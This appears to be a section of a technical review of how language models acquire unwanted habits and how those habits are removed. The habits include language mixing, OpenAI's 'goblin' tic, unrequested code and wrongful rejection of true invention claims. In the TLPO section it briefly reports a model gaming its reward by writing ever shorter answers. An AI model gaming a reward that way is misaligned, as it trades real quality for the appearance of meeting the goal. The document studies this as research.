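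### Does a larger model have weaker habits?

Tülu 3 comes in versions with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, which had the same SFT data and similar training afterwards. Murray and colleagues compared them on the Malay and Python habits and on a third, in which a character's backstory in a mathematics problem leads to a particular solution format. All three sizes had clearly learned the habits, the 8B model most consistently, but the effects didn't decline steadily with size.

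This shows that a very large model can learn an accidental correlation from its SFT data, but three habits and one model of each size are too few to tell how much size matters. Murray and colleagues used the 8B model as their testbed, so they may have been more likely to notice habits that are strong in it. None of the three habits is stray code or text in the wrong language, and some programmers might prefer one of them, giving code without an introduction.

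Size can also affect which habit a model ends up with. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) pretrained small models from scratch on mathematical text and three sets of solved problems. One set, TinyGSM, has solutions in simple Python, another has code in a different style, and the third has prose. They then trained the models with RL, rewarding only correct answers. A 150-million-parameter model soon wrote almost nothing but TinyGSM-style code. A 1-billion-parameter model pretrained on the same mixture settled on prose, although prose had been its least common format. Zhao and colleagues think the larger model was better able to solve problems in words, while the smaller one needed the simpler structure of code.

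### How RL selects one form

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, analyse a simplified version of this process. They treat a model as a mixture of fixed ways of responding, much like the earlier sum over datasets, but with weights that are the same for every prompt:

π(y | x) = Σᵢ wᵢ πᵢ(y | x), with wᵢ = e^ηᵢ / Σⱼ e^ηⱼ.

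RL changes each ηᵢ in the direction that raises the average reward R̄. If rᵢ is the average reward for responding in way i, then

dηᵢ/dt = wᵢ (rᵢ − R̄).

Over time, only the ways with the highest reward keep any weight. Now suppose that two of them, a and b, both earn the highest reward, r\*. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

d(η_a − η_b)/dt = (w_a − w_b)(r\* − R̄).

The right-hand side is positive if *a* is more common than *b* and the model's average reward is still below the maximum. The more common form therefore becomes even more common relative to the other, although both earn the same reward. This depends on how the training updates the weights, and Barzdukas and colleagues note that another standard method would leave the ratio of *a* to *b* unchanged.

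One result from Zhao and colleagues looks like this kind of amplification. A model pretrained only on TinyGSM at first used two kinds of quotation mark around the description at the start of a Python function. During RL it settled on one of them, although the choice can't affect whether the answer is correct.

Other results from *Echo Chamber* fit the formula less well. In one mixture, 62% of the model's solutions before RL were in the second code style and 28% were in TinyGSM's. RL moved the model to TinyGSM's style, which was more accurate. Zhao and colleagues then doubled the amount of the second style in pretraining. The model started with similar proportions of the two styles, and TinyGSM's was again more accurate, but RL moved the model to the second style and its accuracy fell. According to the formula, the more accurate style should eventually have dominated. A developer therefore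 can't count on RL to lead to the better form, or predict which form will dominate from how common each is at the start.

### OpenAI's goblins

RL can also create a habit, as it did with a word in OpenAI's models. That habit fits the definition of a verbal tic in *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), a recurrent expression "only weakly tied to local communicative need". It involves neither markup nor the wrong language.

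OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) says that its models increasingly put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. The company first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, when users complained that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar and staff checked it for verbal tics. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the model's launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI doesn't say how common the words were before, so these figures don't show how often users saw them.

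The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and the mentions of goblins were concentrated in the "Nerdy" personality, which users could choose and whose instructions asked the model to be playful. It accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions, or roughly 78 times as many per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

The playful instructions could explain part of the difference. To see whether training also contributed, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare outputs from RL that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to the outputs with these words in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit. If these words had no effect on the reward, we would expect about 50%.

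OpenAI had applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but during training, mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same relative proportion in samples without those instructions. The absolute increase would be much smaller in those samples if goblins started out much rarer there. But nearly all of ChatGPT's responses came from outside the Nerdy personality, so even a small increase could reach many users. Barzdukas and colleagues' formula gives a simple picture of this transfer. It includes a weight that is the same for every prompt, so raising it for one kind of prompt raises it for all of them.

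### How reused outputs can spread a habit

OpenAI describes a feedback loop that could have spread the word further:

1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded examples contain a distinctive word.
3. The word appears more often in the outputs that the model generates during training.
4. Developers use some of those outputs for SFT.
5. The model becomes more likely to produce the word.

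OpenAI searched the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as tics, but most uses of "frog" were legitimate. By this stage the habit fit the definition of corpus imprinting, because "goblin" had become common in the training data.

Reuse alone wouldn't make the habit grow. Suppose 2% of a model's answers mention goblins, and its answers make up half of the next model's SFT data. If the other half has no goblins, only 1% of the examples mention them, and a model that matched this data would use the word half as often as its predecessor. The habit would grow only if something more than doubled that rate. The reward could do this, and so could developers who prefer playful outputs when choosing which to reuse.

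GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did, although OpenAI never offered it with the Nerdy personality. Training on reused outputs may be the reason. But GPT-5.5 started training before OpenAI found the cause, and OpenAI doesn't say whether that training included the Nerdy reward. It also doesn't report testing what happens when the examples with creature words are removed. The evidence that the reward favoured goblins is fairly strong, but the reuse of outputs is a plausible explanation that OpenAI hasn't tested separately.

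OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and mentions of the creatures in GPT-5.4 Thinking fell. For later training, it removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered out data containing creature words. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, so OpenAI added an instruction against goblins to that model's prompt in Codex. It also published a command that lets users who like the creatures remove the instruction.

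Developers can also clean outputs before reusing them. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek included reasoning from an earlier model, R1-Zero, in the first supervised fine-tuning data for its R1 model. R1-Zero tended to mix languages, and DeepSeek filtered its outputs and had people correct them before training R1 on them.

### Why a reward for correct answers permits language mixing

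R1-Zero was an early test of reinforcement learning without supervised fine-tuning. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training it directly from a base model, with one reward for correct answers and another for putting the reasoning and the answer inside the right tags. R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, the text it writes before its final answer. DeepSeek attributes this to the base model's training data, which was mostly in those two languages.

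The training method doesn't take account of language at all. For each question, the model wrote 16 answers, and the training calculated an "advantage" for each one:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. Suppose that 4 of the 16 answers mix languages and 3 of those are correct, while 6 of the other 12 are correct. If we ignore the reward for tags, a correct answer has an advantage of about 0.88 and a wrong one about −1.13. The answers that mix languages then average 0.38 and the others −0.13, so training on this question favours mixing, whether the mixing helped or the model was lucky. Over many questions, the effect of luck should mostly cancel out, leaving any real difference in accuracy. Zhang and colleagues point to evidence that models reason less well in languages with little training data. If so,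 such a reward would consistently favour the stronger language.

Barzdukas and colleagues showed this effect in a controlled experiment. They fine-tuned a small Gemma model on multiple-choice questions, each labeled A or B. In the training data, reasoning in English was followed by correct answers to A questions and refusals of B questions, while reasoning in Chinese was followed by the reverse. They then used RL on B questions only, with a reward for the final answer.

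| | Reasons in Chinese, A questions | Reasons in Chinese, B questions | Correct, A questions | Correct, B questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 40% | 42% | 55% | 38% |
| After RL on B | 95% | 97% | 11% | 87% |

The model also switched to Chinese on the A questions, where reasoning in Chinese led it to refuse. So a reward that ignored language changed the model's language even on prompts outside the RL data. Barzdukas and colleagues deliberately tied correct answers to a language, so the experiment shows that this can happen, but not how often it happens in ordinary training.

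To make R1 easier to read, DeepSeek added a reward equal to the proportion of words in the reasoning that were in the target language. In a test on a 7-billion-parameter model, language consistency gradually declined during RL without this reward but remained stable with it. Math results were about the same with the reward, and coding results were slightly worse. This is the main evidence for DeepSeek's often-repeated finding that enforcing language consistency reduces performance.

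Later work suggests that rewarding language consistency doesn't have to reduce accuracy. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) cites an experiment in which a reward for accuracy alone reduced a small model's language consistency to zero, and adding a reward for consistency repaired it with no loss of accuracy. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) describes models that learned to reason and answer in Cantonese from a reward that multiplies the language score by the other scores. With multiplication, a correct answer with reasoning entirely in the wrong language would earn nothing, whereas it would still earn the points for correctness under DeepSeek's reward if that reward is a sum of the scores.

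### Reasoning and final answers

*Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that models mixed languages mainly in their reasoning, and did so more on harder tasks, while their final answers tended to stay in the user's language. It suggests this difference arises because training usually judges only the answer.

Shafique and Marchisio found in *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) that this separation between the language of reasoning and the language of the answer holds for some models but not others. They gave models mathematics problems in eight languages and at four levels of difficulty, and told them to reason and answer in the language of the problem. Qwen3-30B-Thinking never reasoned in Arabic when asked to, but on the hardest problems it still answered in the right language at least 90% of the time for each of the eight languages. The other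 four reasoning models fell below 90% in six or seven of the eight. On Chinese problems, OLMo 3 7B Think answered in Chinese 77.6% of the time at the easiest level and 13.9% at the next.

The change can be sudden, and accuracy sometimes rises with it. The table shows how DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B did on the two easiest levels.

| Language | Accuracy, easiest level | Accuracy, next level | Reasons in the right language, easiest level | Reasons in the right language, next level |
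|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 47.5% | 50.9% | 97.9% | 1.6% |
| Swahili | 4.5% | 35.7% | 89.9% | 1.9% |
| Telugu | 22.9% | 41.9% | 99.2% | 11.7% |

The problems at the second level are meant to be harder, so the most likely explanation is that the model reasons better in the language it switches to. Since the two levels contain different problems, the comparison doesn't measure how much the switch helped. The model's answers also changed language, and in Bengali the share in the right language fell from 98.1% to 0.5%.

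DeepSeek made this model by fine-tuning a Qwen base model on data from the R1 project, so it learned to reason from another model's outputs. Reinforcement learning on this model is therefore not the cause. Supervised fine-tuning on reused outputs can evidently produce a model that switches out of the user's language on hard problems, even though R1's own training included a reward for language consistency.

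### Can mixing languages help?

Language mixing is harder to call an error if it improves a model's reasoning, at least in text that the user may never read. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* makes the main case that it does. The paper studied QwQ-32B-Preview, an Alibaba reasoning model that mixed languages in 77.4% of its answers to Chinese mathematics problems. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a related model without this kind of RL, did so in 8.8%. Blocking every English word lowered QwQ's accuracy on a set of 500 problems by 5.6 percentage points.

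Some of the switches have a plausible use. The English word "undefined", for example, has a precise mathematical meaning and takes one token, while the Chinese alternatives take two and are more ambiguous. Others look more like imprints. For example, the model sometimes wrote "Final Answer" in English at the end of Chinese reasoning, which may come from its SFT data, according to the paper.

The loss of 5.6 points doesn't prove that mixing itself was useful. As the paper acknowledges, blocking words can harm a model by forcing it to continue with words it would not otherwise have produced. But on problems from China's college entrance examination, the model did better when restricted to Chinese. The paper attributes this to the model being stronger in Chinese on these problems but still switching to English, a habit that usually helps. If so, the benefit comes from using the stronger language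 for each problem, which the model doesn't always do.

In the same paper, a small classifier trained to predict whether a switch would help was used to block some switches and force others. Average accuracy rose by 1.62 points on the first set of problems and 2.92 on the examination problems. The gains varied widely between repeated tests (standard deviations of 1.01 and 2.12 points), so they only modestly support the idea that well-chosen switches help.

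The evidence that RL causes language mixing is also inconsistent. In another model, the paper found that switches became more frequent as RL continued, and that answers with switches scored better than other answers to the same problem. But it found language mixing in only 10.9% of R1-Zero's answers to Chinese problems, compared with 27.1% of R1's, although DeepSeek trained only R1 to use language consistently. The paper suggests that this is because its tests always selected the most likely token, whereas DeepSeek sampled at random.

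Developers can also teach a model to mix languages on purpose. *Pushing on Multilingual Reasoning Models with Language-Mixed Chain-of-Thought* (2025) used a model to write training examples that reasoned in English but kept names, quotations and key terms in Korean. In most cases, models trained on these examples did better than models trained to reason only in English or only in Korean. This supports mixing languages by a consistent rule that gives each one a particular purpose. It provides little evidence about whether a model benefits from the unplanned switches that a reward for correct answers leaves in place.

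## What removes the habit?

Changing the training data can remove a habit entirely, as it did when Murray and colleagues deleted "I hope it is correct" from Tülu 3's examples. Developers who can't retrain a model can make stray foreign words much rarer by adjusting its token probabilities or internal activations. Researchers have tested those methods on wrong-language text but not on stray code or markup, and have seldom checked whether they also remove foreign words that belong in the answer.

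### Deleting examples or adding counterexamples

Asked when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, Tülu 3 replies that he did not invent it. Murray and colleagues attribute this error to CoCoNot, a dataset of roughly 11,000 prompts used to train the model to push back against users and reject false premises. In about 250 of these prompts, the user asks when someone invented something they didn't invent, such as when James Watt invented the airplane. A model can answer all 250 correctly by rejecting every question of the form "When did X invent Y?"

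Murray and colleagues varied the number of these rejections in the training data and the number of added examples that accept true attributions. Removing rejections and adding acceptances each reduced the error, and the models still rejected false attributions more than 90% of the time. Adding acceptances does more to teach the model when not to reject, because a model that rejects every attribution gets those examples wrong during training. Removing rejections only weakens the link between the format and rejection.

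Dropping the whole of CoCoNot also made the models less likely to reject true attributions, although nearly all of its other prompts have nothing to do with this format. The wider dataset probably makes contradiction more common in general, and the invention questions then raise it further for one kind of prompt. As a hypothetical example, suppose the 250 invention questions multiply the odds of a wrongful rejection by four. They would raise a background rate of 5% to about 17%, but a background rate of 20% to 50%. A developer therefore can't judge a small dataset by testing it alone, because the same examples could look almost harmless in one mixture and cause an obvious fault in another.

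Deletion works best when the model learns nothing useful from the examples, as with the short stories that answer practical questions in Tülu 3's data, or when a filter can detect the habit by a rare word, as OpenAI's filter for creature words does. It works poorly for Tülu 3's unrequested code because the model also learns to program from the coding examples. In the simplified mixture described earlier, a formal word appears in 1,700 of 94,000 coding examples and 300 of 846,000 others. To make it equally common in both, a developer could add about 15,000 non-coding examples that contain the word, or reword all but about 33 of the 1,700 coding prompts. Rewording takes much less work and doesn't change the programs. Murray and colleagues tried neither, and the true numbers would be larger because the real cue is formal vocabulary in general.

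### Adding the missing languages

Llama 3 probably answered Korean questions in English because it was trained on too few Korean examples, so there was little bad data to remove. In Cohere's experiments with Command R, making just 10% of the SFT data multilingual almost eliminated answers in the wrong language. Stray wrong-language words remained in otherwise correct answers, and preference tuning made them slightly more common.

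Further training can also damage other abilities. *TLPO*, from Samsung SDS, compares several methods on four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, in Chinese, Arabic, Korean and Japanese. DPO and ORPO, two forms of preference tuning, train on pairs of whole responses. TLPO (token-level policy optimisation) changes only the choice of token where an error starts. The table gives averages, with English words not counted as errors.

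| Training | Responses with no wrong-language words | Accuracy on general tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.68% | 58.35% |
| SFT | 99.14% | 50.71% |
| DPO | 98.31% | 55.94% |
| ORPO | 97.27% | 55.12% |
| TLPO | 99.19% | 58.08% |

SFT removed almost as many errors as TLPO, so TLPO's main advantage is that it does less harm to accuracy on other tasks. The loss after SFT may be due more to the dataset than to SFT in general, because accuracy fell from 78.5% to 59.4% on English school mathematics but rose from 50.1% to 56.5% on a set of difficult reasoning tasks. The evidence against ORPO is more consistent, since Zhang and colleagues also found that it lowered accuracy, by 2.9 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 4.1 for Qwen3-8B. However, both teams were comparing ORPO with their own methods and may have tuned it less carefully.

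### How token-level training works

TLPO trains a model as follows:

1. The model answers a prompt, and a detector finds the confusion point. If there isn't one, the method skips the answer.
2. The method takes the 16 most likely tokens at that position and has the model continue each one for three more tokens. The continuation is necessary because some tokens contain only part of a character.
3. Each candidate gets a reward R that depends on whether it leads to text in the wrong language.
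4. Training raises the probability of candidates with a positive advantage and lowers the rest, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

The advantage of candidate *i* is

Aᵢ = pᵢ (Rᵢ − μ) / Z,

where pᵢ is its original probability, μ is the average reward weighted by probability, and Z scales the advantages so that their absolute values add up to 1. Suppose there are only three candidates: a Chinese token with a probability of 0.5, and two Korean tokens with 0.3 and 0.1. If the right language earns 1 and the wrong one 0, μ is 0.44 and the advantages are −0.5, 0.375 and 0.125. The two Korean tokens keep their ratio of three to one, which helps to preserve what the model has learned about which Korean word fits better.

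When Samsung's researchers used reinforcement learning to reward whole answers, with +1 for an answer without language confusion and −1 for one with it, the answers became progressively shorter. A shorter answer has fewer chances to contain a foreign word, so the model could earn the reward by writing less. The researchers left these results out of the comparison.

TLPO's effect on code-switching depends on what the detector counts as an error. In the main experiment, the detector didn't count English terms, so training didn't directly discourage them. When it also counted English, the share of error-free responses rose from 63.27% to 77.59%, but accuracy fell from 58.24% to 56.17%. *TLPO* attributes the drop in accuracy to suppressing English, which the models rely on for knowledge and reasoning. It doesn't report whether people found the remaining or missing English words appropriate.

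### A gate that blocks tokens

The Language Confusion Gate, which Zhang and colleagues developed, leaves the model's parameters unchanged and blocks certain tokens as it writes. It works in four steps:

1. A program sorts the vocabulary into four families: Chinese and Japanese, Latin, symbols, and all other scripts. Of the 151,936 tokens in Qwen3's vocabulary, 94,666 are Latin and 27,658 are Chinese or Japanese.
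2. At each position in about 78,000 training samples, the program divides every token's score by the length of its embedding, because long embeddings favour some languages. It then lists the families that appear among the most likely tokens.
3. A small two-layer network learns to predict these families from the language model's final internal state.
4. During generation, the network predicts which families are acceptable for the next token. If sampling could draw a token from an unacceptable family, the gate blocks that family.

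The gate never blocks symbols or the family of other scripts, and it always allows the family of the most recent non-symbol token. It also does nothing if the model's strongest candidates include no token from a predicted family.

The table shows the percentage of translations with at least one stray character, in the test where the correct translation contains no Latin letters.

| Model | Chinese or Japanese, without gate | With gate | Latin, without gate | With gate |
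|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1.0 | 0.0 | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.5 | 0.1 | 12.1 | 2.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.0 | 0.4 | 8.4 | 2.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Translation quality hardly changed. A gate trained without the adjustment for embedding length left Latin letters in 6.2% of Qwen3-8B's translations, compared with 2.0% for a gate trained with it. Always choosing the most likely token reduced the same model's stray Chinese and Japanese only from 4.5% to 4.2%.

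Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the gate preserves legitimate code-switching. In translations where human judges had found Qwen3-8B's use of English natural, the gate allowed 86.7% of the switches. At that rate, an answer that needed three English terms would keep all three about 65% of the time, if the gate treated each independently. In a second test, on sentences where Latin letters are sometimes appropriate, the share of Qwen3-8B's translations containing them fell from 46.34% to 25.90%, compared with 38.36% for the reference translations. Some of the lost English was probably unnecessary, but a result this far below the references suggests that the gate also removes useful terms. Zhang and colleagues are more optimistic, noting that Claude Sonnet 4 used Latin letters in only 23.29% of its translations.

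The gate can't separate languages within a family, such as Spanish and English. It also wouldn't have stopped OLMo 3 from putting a Russian word into a Korean answer, because it never blocks Cyrillic. It seems unsuited to models that write whole answers in English, too. The gate would learn to accept English from such a model's own predictions, and once an English word had appeared, the rule about the previous token would keep allowing more.

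### Switching off neurons

Nie and colleagues switched off 100 neurons in Llama 3 8B by setting their output to zero, and the result depended heavily on how they chose the neurons. When they chose the neurons that most often ranked as important at confusion points, the share of lines in the right language stayed at about 36%. When they chose the neurons whose importance had fallen most in a multilingual version of the model, the share rose to 77.8%.

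The edited model reached only 40.3% in Korean and 50.0% in Japanese, while the multilingual version scored about 98%, so Nie and colleagues are generous in describing the result as on par with multilingual tuning for most languages. Editing slightly reduced accuracy on a multilingual test of logical inference, from 46.4% to 44.9%. The edited model also avoided the HTML tags that the multilingual version sometimes produced.

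Finding the neurons required a multilingual version of the model, so a developer without one can't use this method in place of multilingual tuning. Its effect on code-switching is unknown. The test classifies whole lines, so it would rarely detect that a Korean answer had lost an appropriate English term.

### Steering the activations

A steering vector is a list of numbers added to a model's activations to change its output in a particular way. In *ReCoVeR the Target Language*, Sterz, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) calculate one for each language from the same sentences in many languages. At each layer, they average the activations for one language and subtract the average across all languages. Because the sentences mean the same thing in every language, the difference should mostly represent the language itself.

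If a French prompt asks for an answer in German, the method changes each activation h to

h + α (r_German − r_French) / ‖r_German − r_French‖,

where r is the vector for each language and α sets the strength. This pushes the model towards German and away from French.

The method helped most when the prompt was in one language and asked for an answer in another. On a set of such questions with non-English prompts, Llama 3.1 8B's line-level score rose from 33.1% to 93.7%. The share of answers that were both correct and in the requested language rose from 16.6% to 25.4%. The method made little difference when the answer only had to match the prompt's language. On the Language Confusion Benchmark, Llama's score rose from 98.7% to 99.1%, and the smaller Gemma 2's score fell from 88.4% to 87.8%. A version of the method with a small trained component raised Gemma's score to 98.1%.

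Sterz and colleagues say the method doesn't sacrifice performance. On a test of general knowledge in five languages, Llama's accuracy changed by at most 0.4 points. But on questions the model had to answer in the language of the prompt, its accuracy fell from 64.4% to 61.3%. An older steering method reduced it to 52.8%.

Sterz and colleagues don't test code-switching. Their method applies the same push at every token after the first, even where an English term would be appropriate, so it could plausibly suppress such terms. Someone also has to specify the target language, which is difficult when a user mixes two languages in one message.

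### Boosting the right tokens

*Language-Aware Token Boosting* describes a simpler method that adds a constant to the score of every token in the target language's script. In the main experiment the constant was 5, which multiplies the odds of a target-language token by e⁵, or about 148. If Thai tokens together had a probability of 2% and English tokens 98%, the boost would raise the Thai probability to about 75%.

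An adaptive version compares the most likely token in the target script with the most likely token outside it. If their probabilities differ by less than 0.8, it adds 1,000 to the target tokens' scores, which effectively blocks everything else. Otherwise it changes nothing, so an English term can survive if it is much more likely than any token in the target script. In one Thai summary, the adaptive version kept the abbreviation "UNODC", while the plain version with too large a boost spelled it out in Thai letters. But an English term with a probability of 0.7 would still be blocked if the most likely Thai token had a probability of 0.2. The paper does not report how often appropriate terms survive.

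Much of the reported gain also comes from the prompt. Llama 3 8B wrote 92.5% of its summaries of Russian text in the wrong language when the prompt didn't name a language. Naming Russian in the prompt reduced this to 2.9%, and boosting reduced it to 0.1%. For French, naming the language and plain boosting each reduced the rate from 40.6% to 0.2%. Boosting Latin letters can't make French more likely than English, so the boosted runs presumably named the language too.

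The method can do harm when a model already writes in the right language. Qwen3-4B wrote all its Hindi summaries in Hindi, but plain boosting lowered a measure of their overlap with reference summaries from 21.81 to 16.57, and the adaptive version lowered it to 18.42. The paper says there was no loss, arguing that boosting preserves the relative probabilities of tokens within a language. That is true, but boosting also changes the probabilities of those tokens relative to all others, which may include the Latin letters of a name.

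### What context and system prompts change

Adding text before a question can weaken a habit without changing the model. Murray and colleagues placed example exchanges before questions about inventions and measured how often Tülu 3 rejected true attributions. Compared with using no examples, the error rate fell when the exchanges accepted true attributions, when they were unrelated, and even when they were rejections from the data that caused the habit. Murray and colleagues suggest that Tülu 3 had learned to reject attributions in short, standalone questions about inventions, and that any earlier text made the prompt less like those in its training data.

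This may also partly explain why Anthropic's published system prompts greatly reduced the failures in Claude models, though they didn't eliminate them. The prompts describe in detail how Claude should behave, so some of their instructions may directly oppose a habit. Testing a system prompt of the same length on an unrelated subject would help separate the two effects.

Tests that send a bare question therefore probably overstate the problem in finished products, where a system prompt and earlier messages usually come first. Such tests are more relevant to developers who send short requests directly to the model. How much the tests overstate the problem is unknown, because context could also introduce its own cues, such as headings in an earlier answer, and Murray and colleagues tested only single responses.

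Prompts seem to work better for setting the response language than for preventing stray words. In *OLA*, explicit rules for choosing a language raised Gemini 3's pass rate on simple English questions containing foreign words from 21.7% to 96.5%, but lowered Qwen 2.5's from 75.2% to 26.0%. When Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B a definition of language confusion and a corrected example, the share of translations with stray Chinese or Japanese fell only from 4.5% to 4.2%. A model that inserts a Chinese character into a Korean sentence is already writing in Korean, so telling it to use Korean adds little.

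### Which remedy suits which cause?

The choice of remedy depends on what produced the habit, and a method that works for one cause may do nothing for another.

| Cause | Example | Suitable remedy | Remedy likely to fall short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty pairs | Tülu 3 answers a practical question with a story | Delete or correct the pairs | A system prompt, which leaves the habit in the model |
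| Unbalanced cues | Formal wording leads to code | Reword prompts or add counterexamples | Deleting the coding data, which also teaches programming |
| Missing languages | Llama 3 answers Korean questions in English | Add examples in more languages | A gate trained on the model's own predictions |
| Token-level bias | Qwen3-8B inserts Chinese characters into translations | A gate or token-level training | An instruction to use the right language |

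The output alone may not reveal the cause. The early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that answered English prompts in Russian probably learned to do so from training pairs in which only the prompt had been translated into English, although it seemed to have a language problem. Adding ordinary Russian conversations would have left those pairs in place. Translating the responses into English or restoring the original prompts would address the likely cause.
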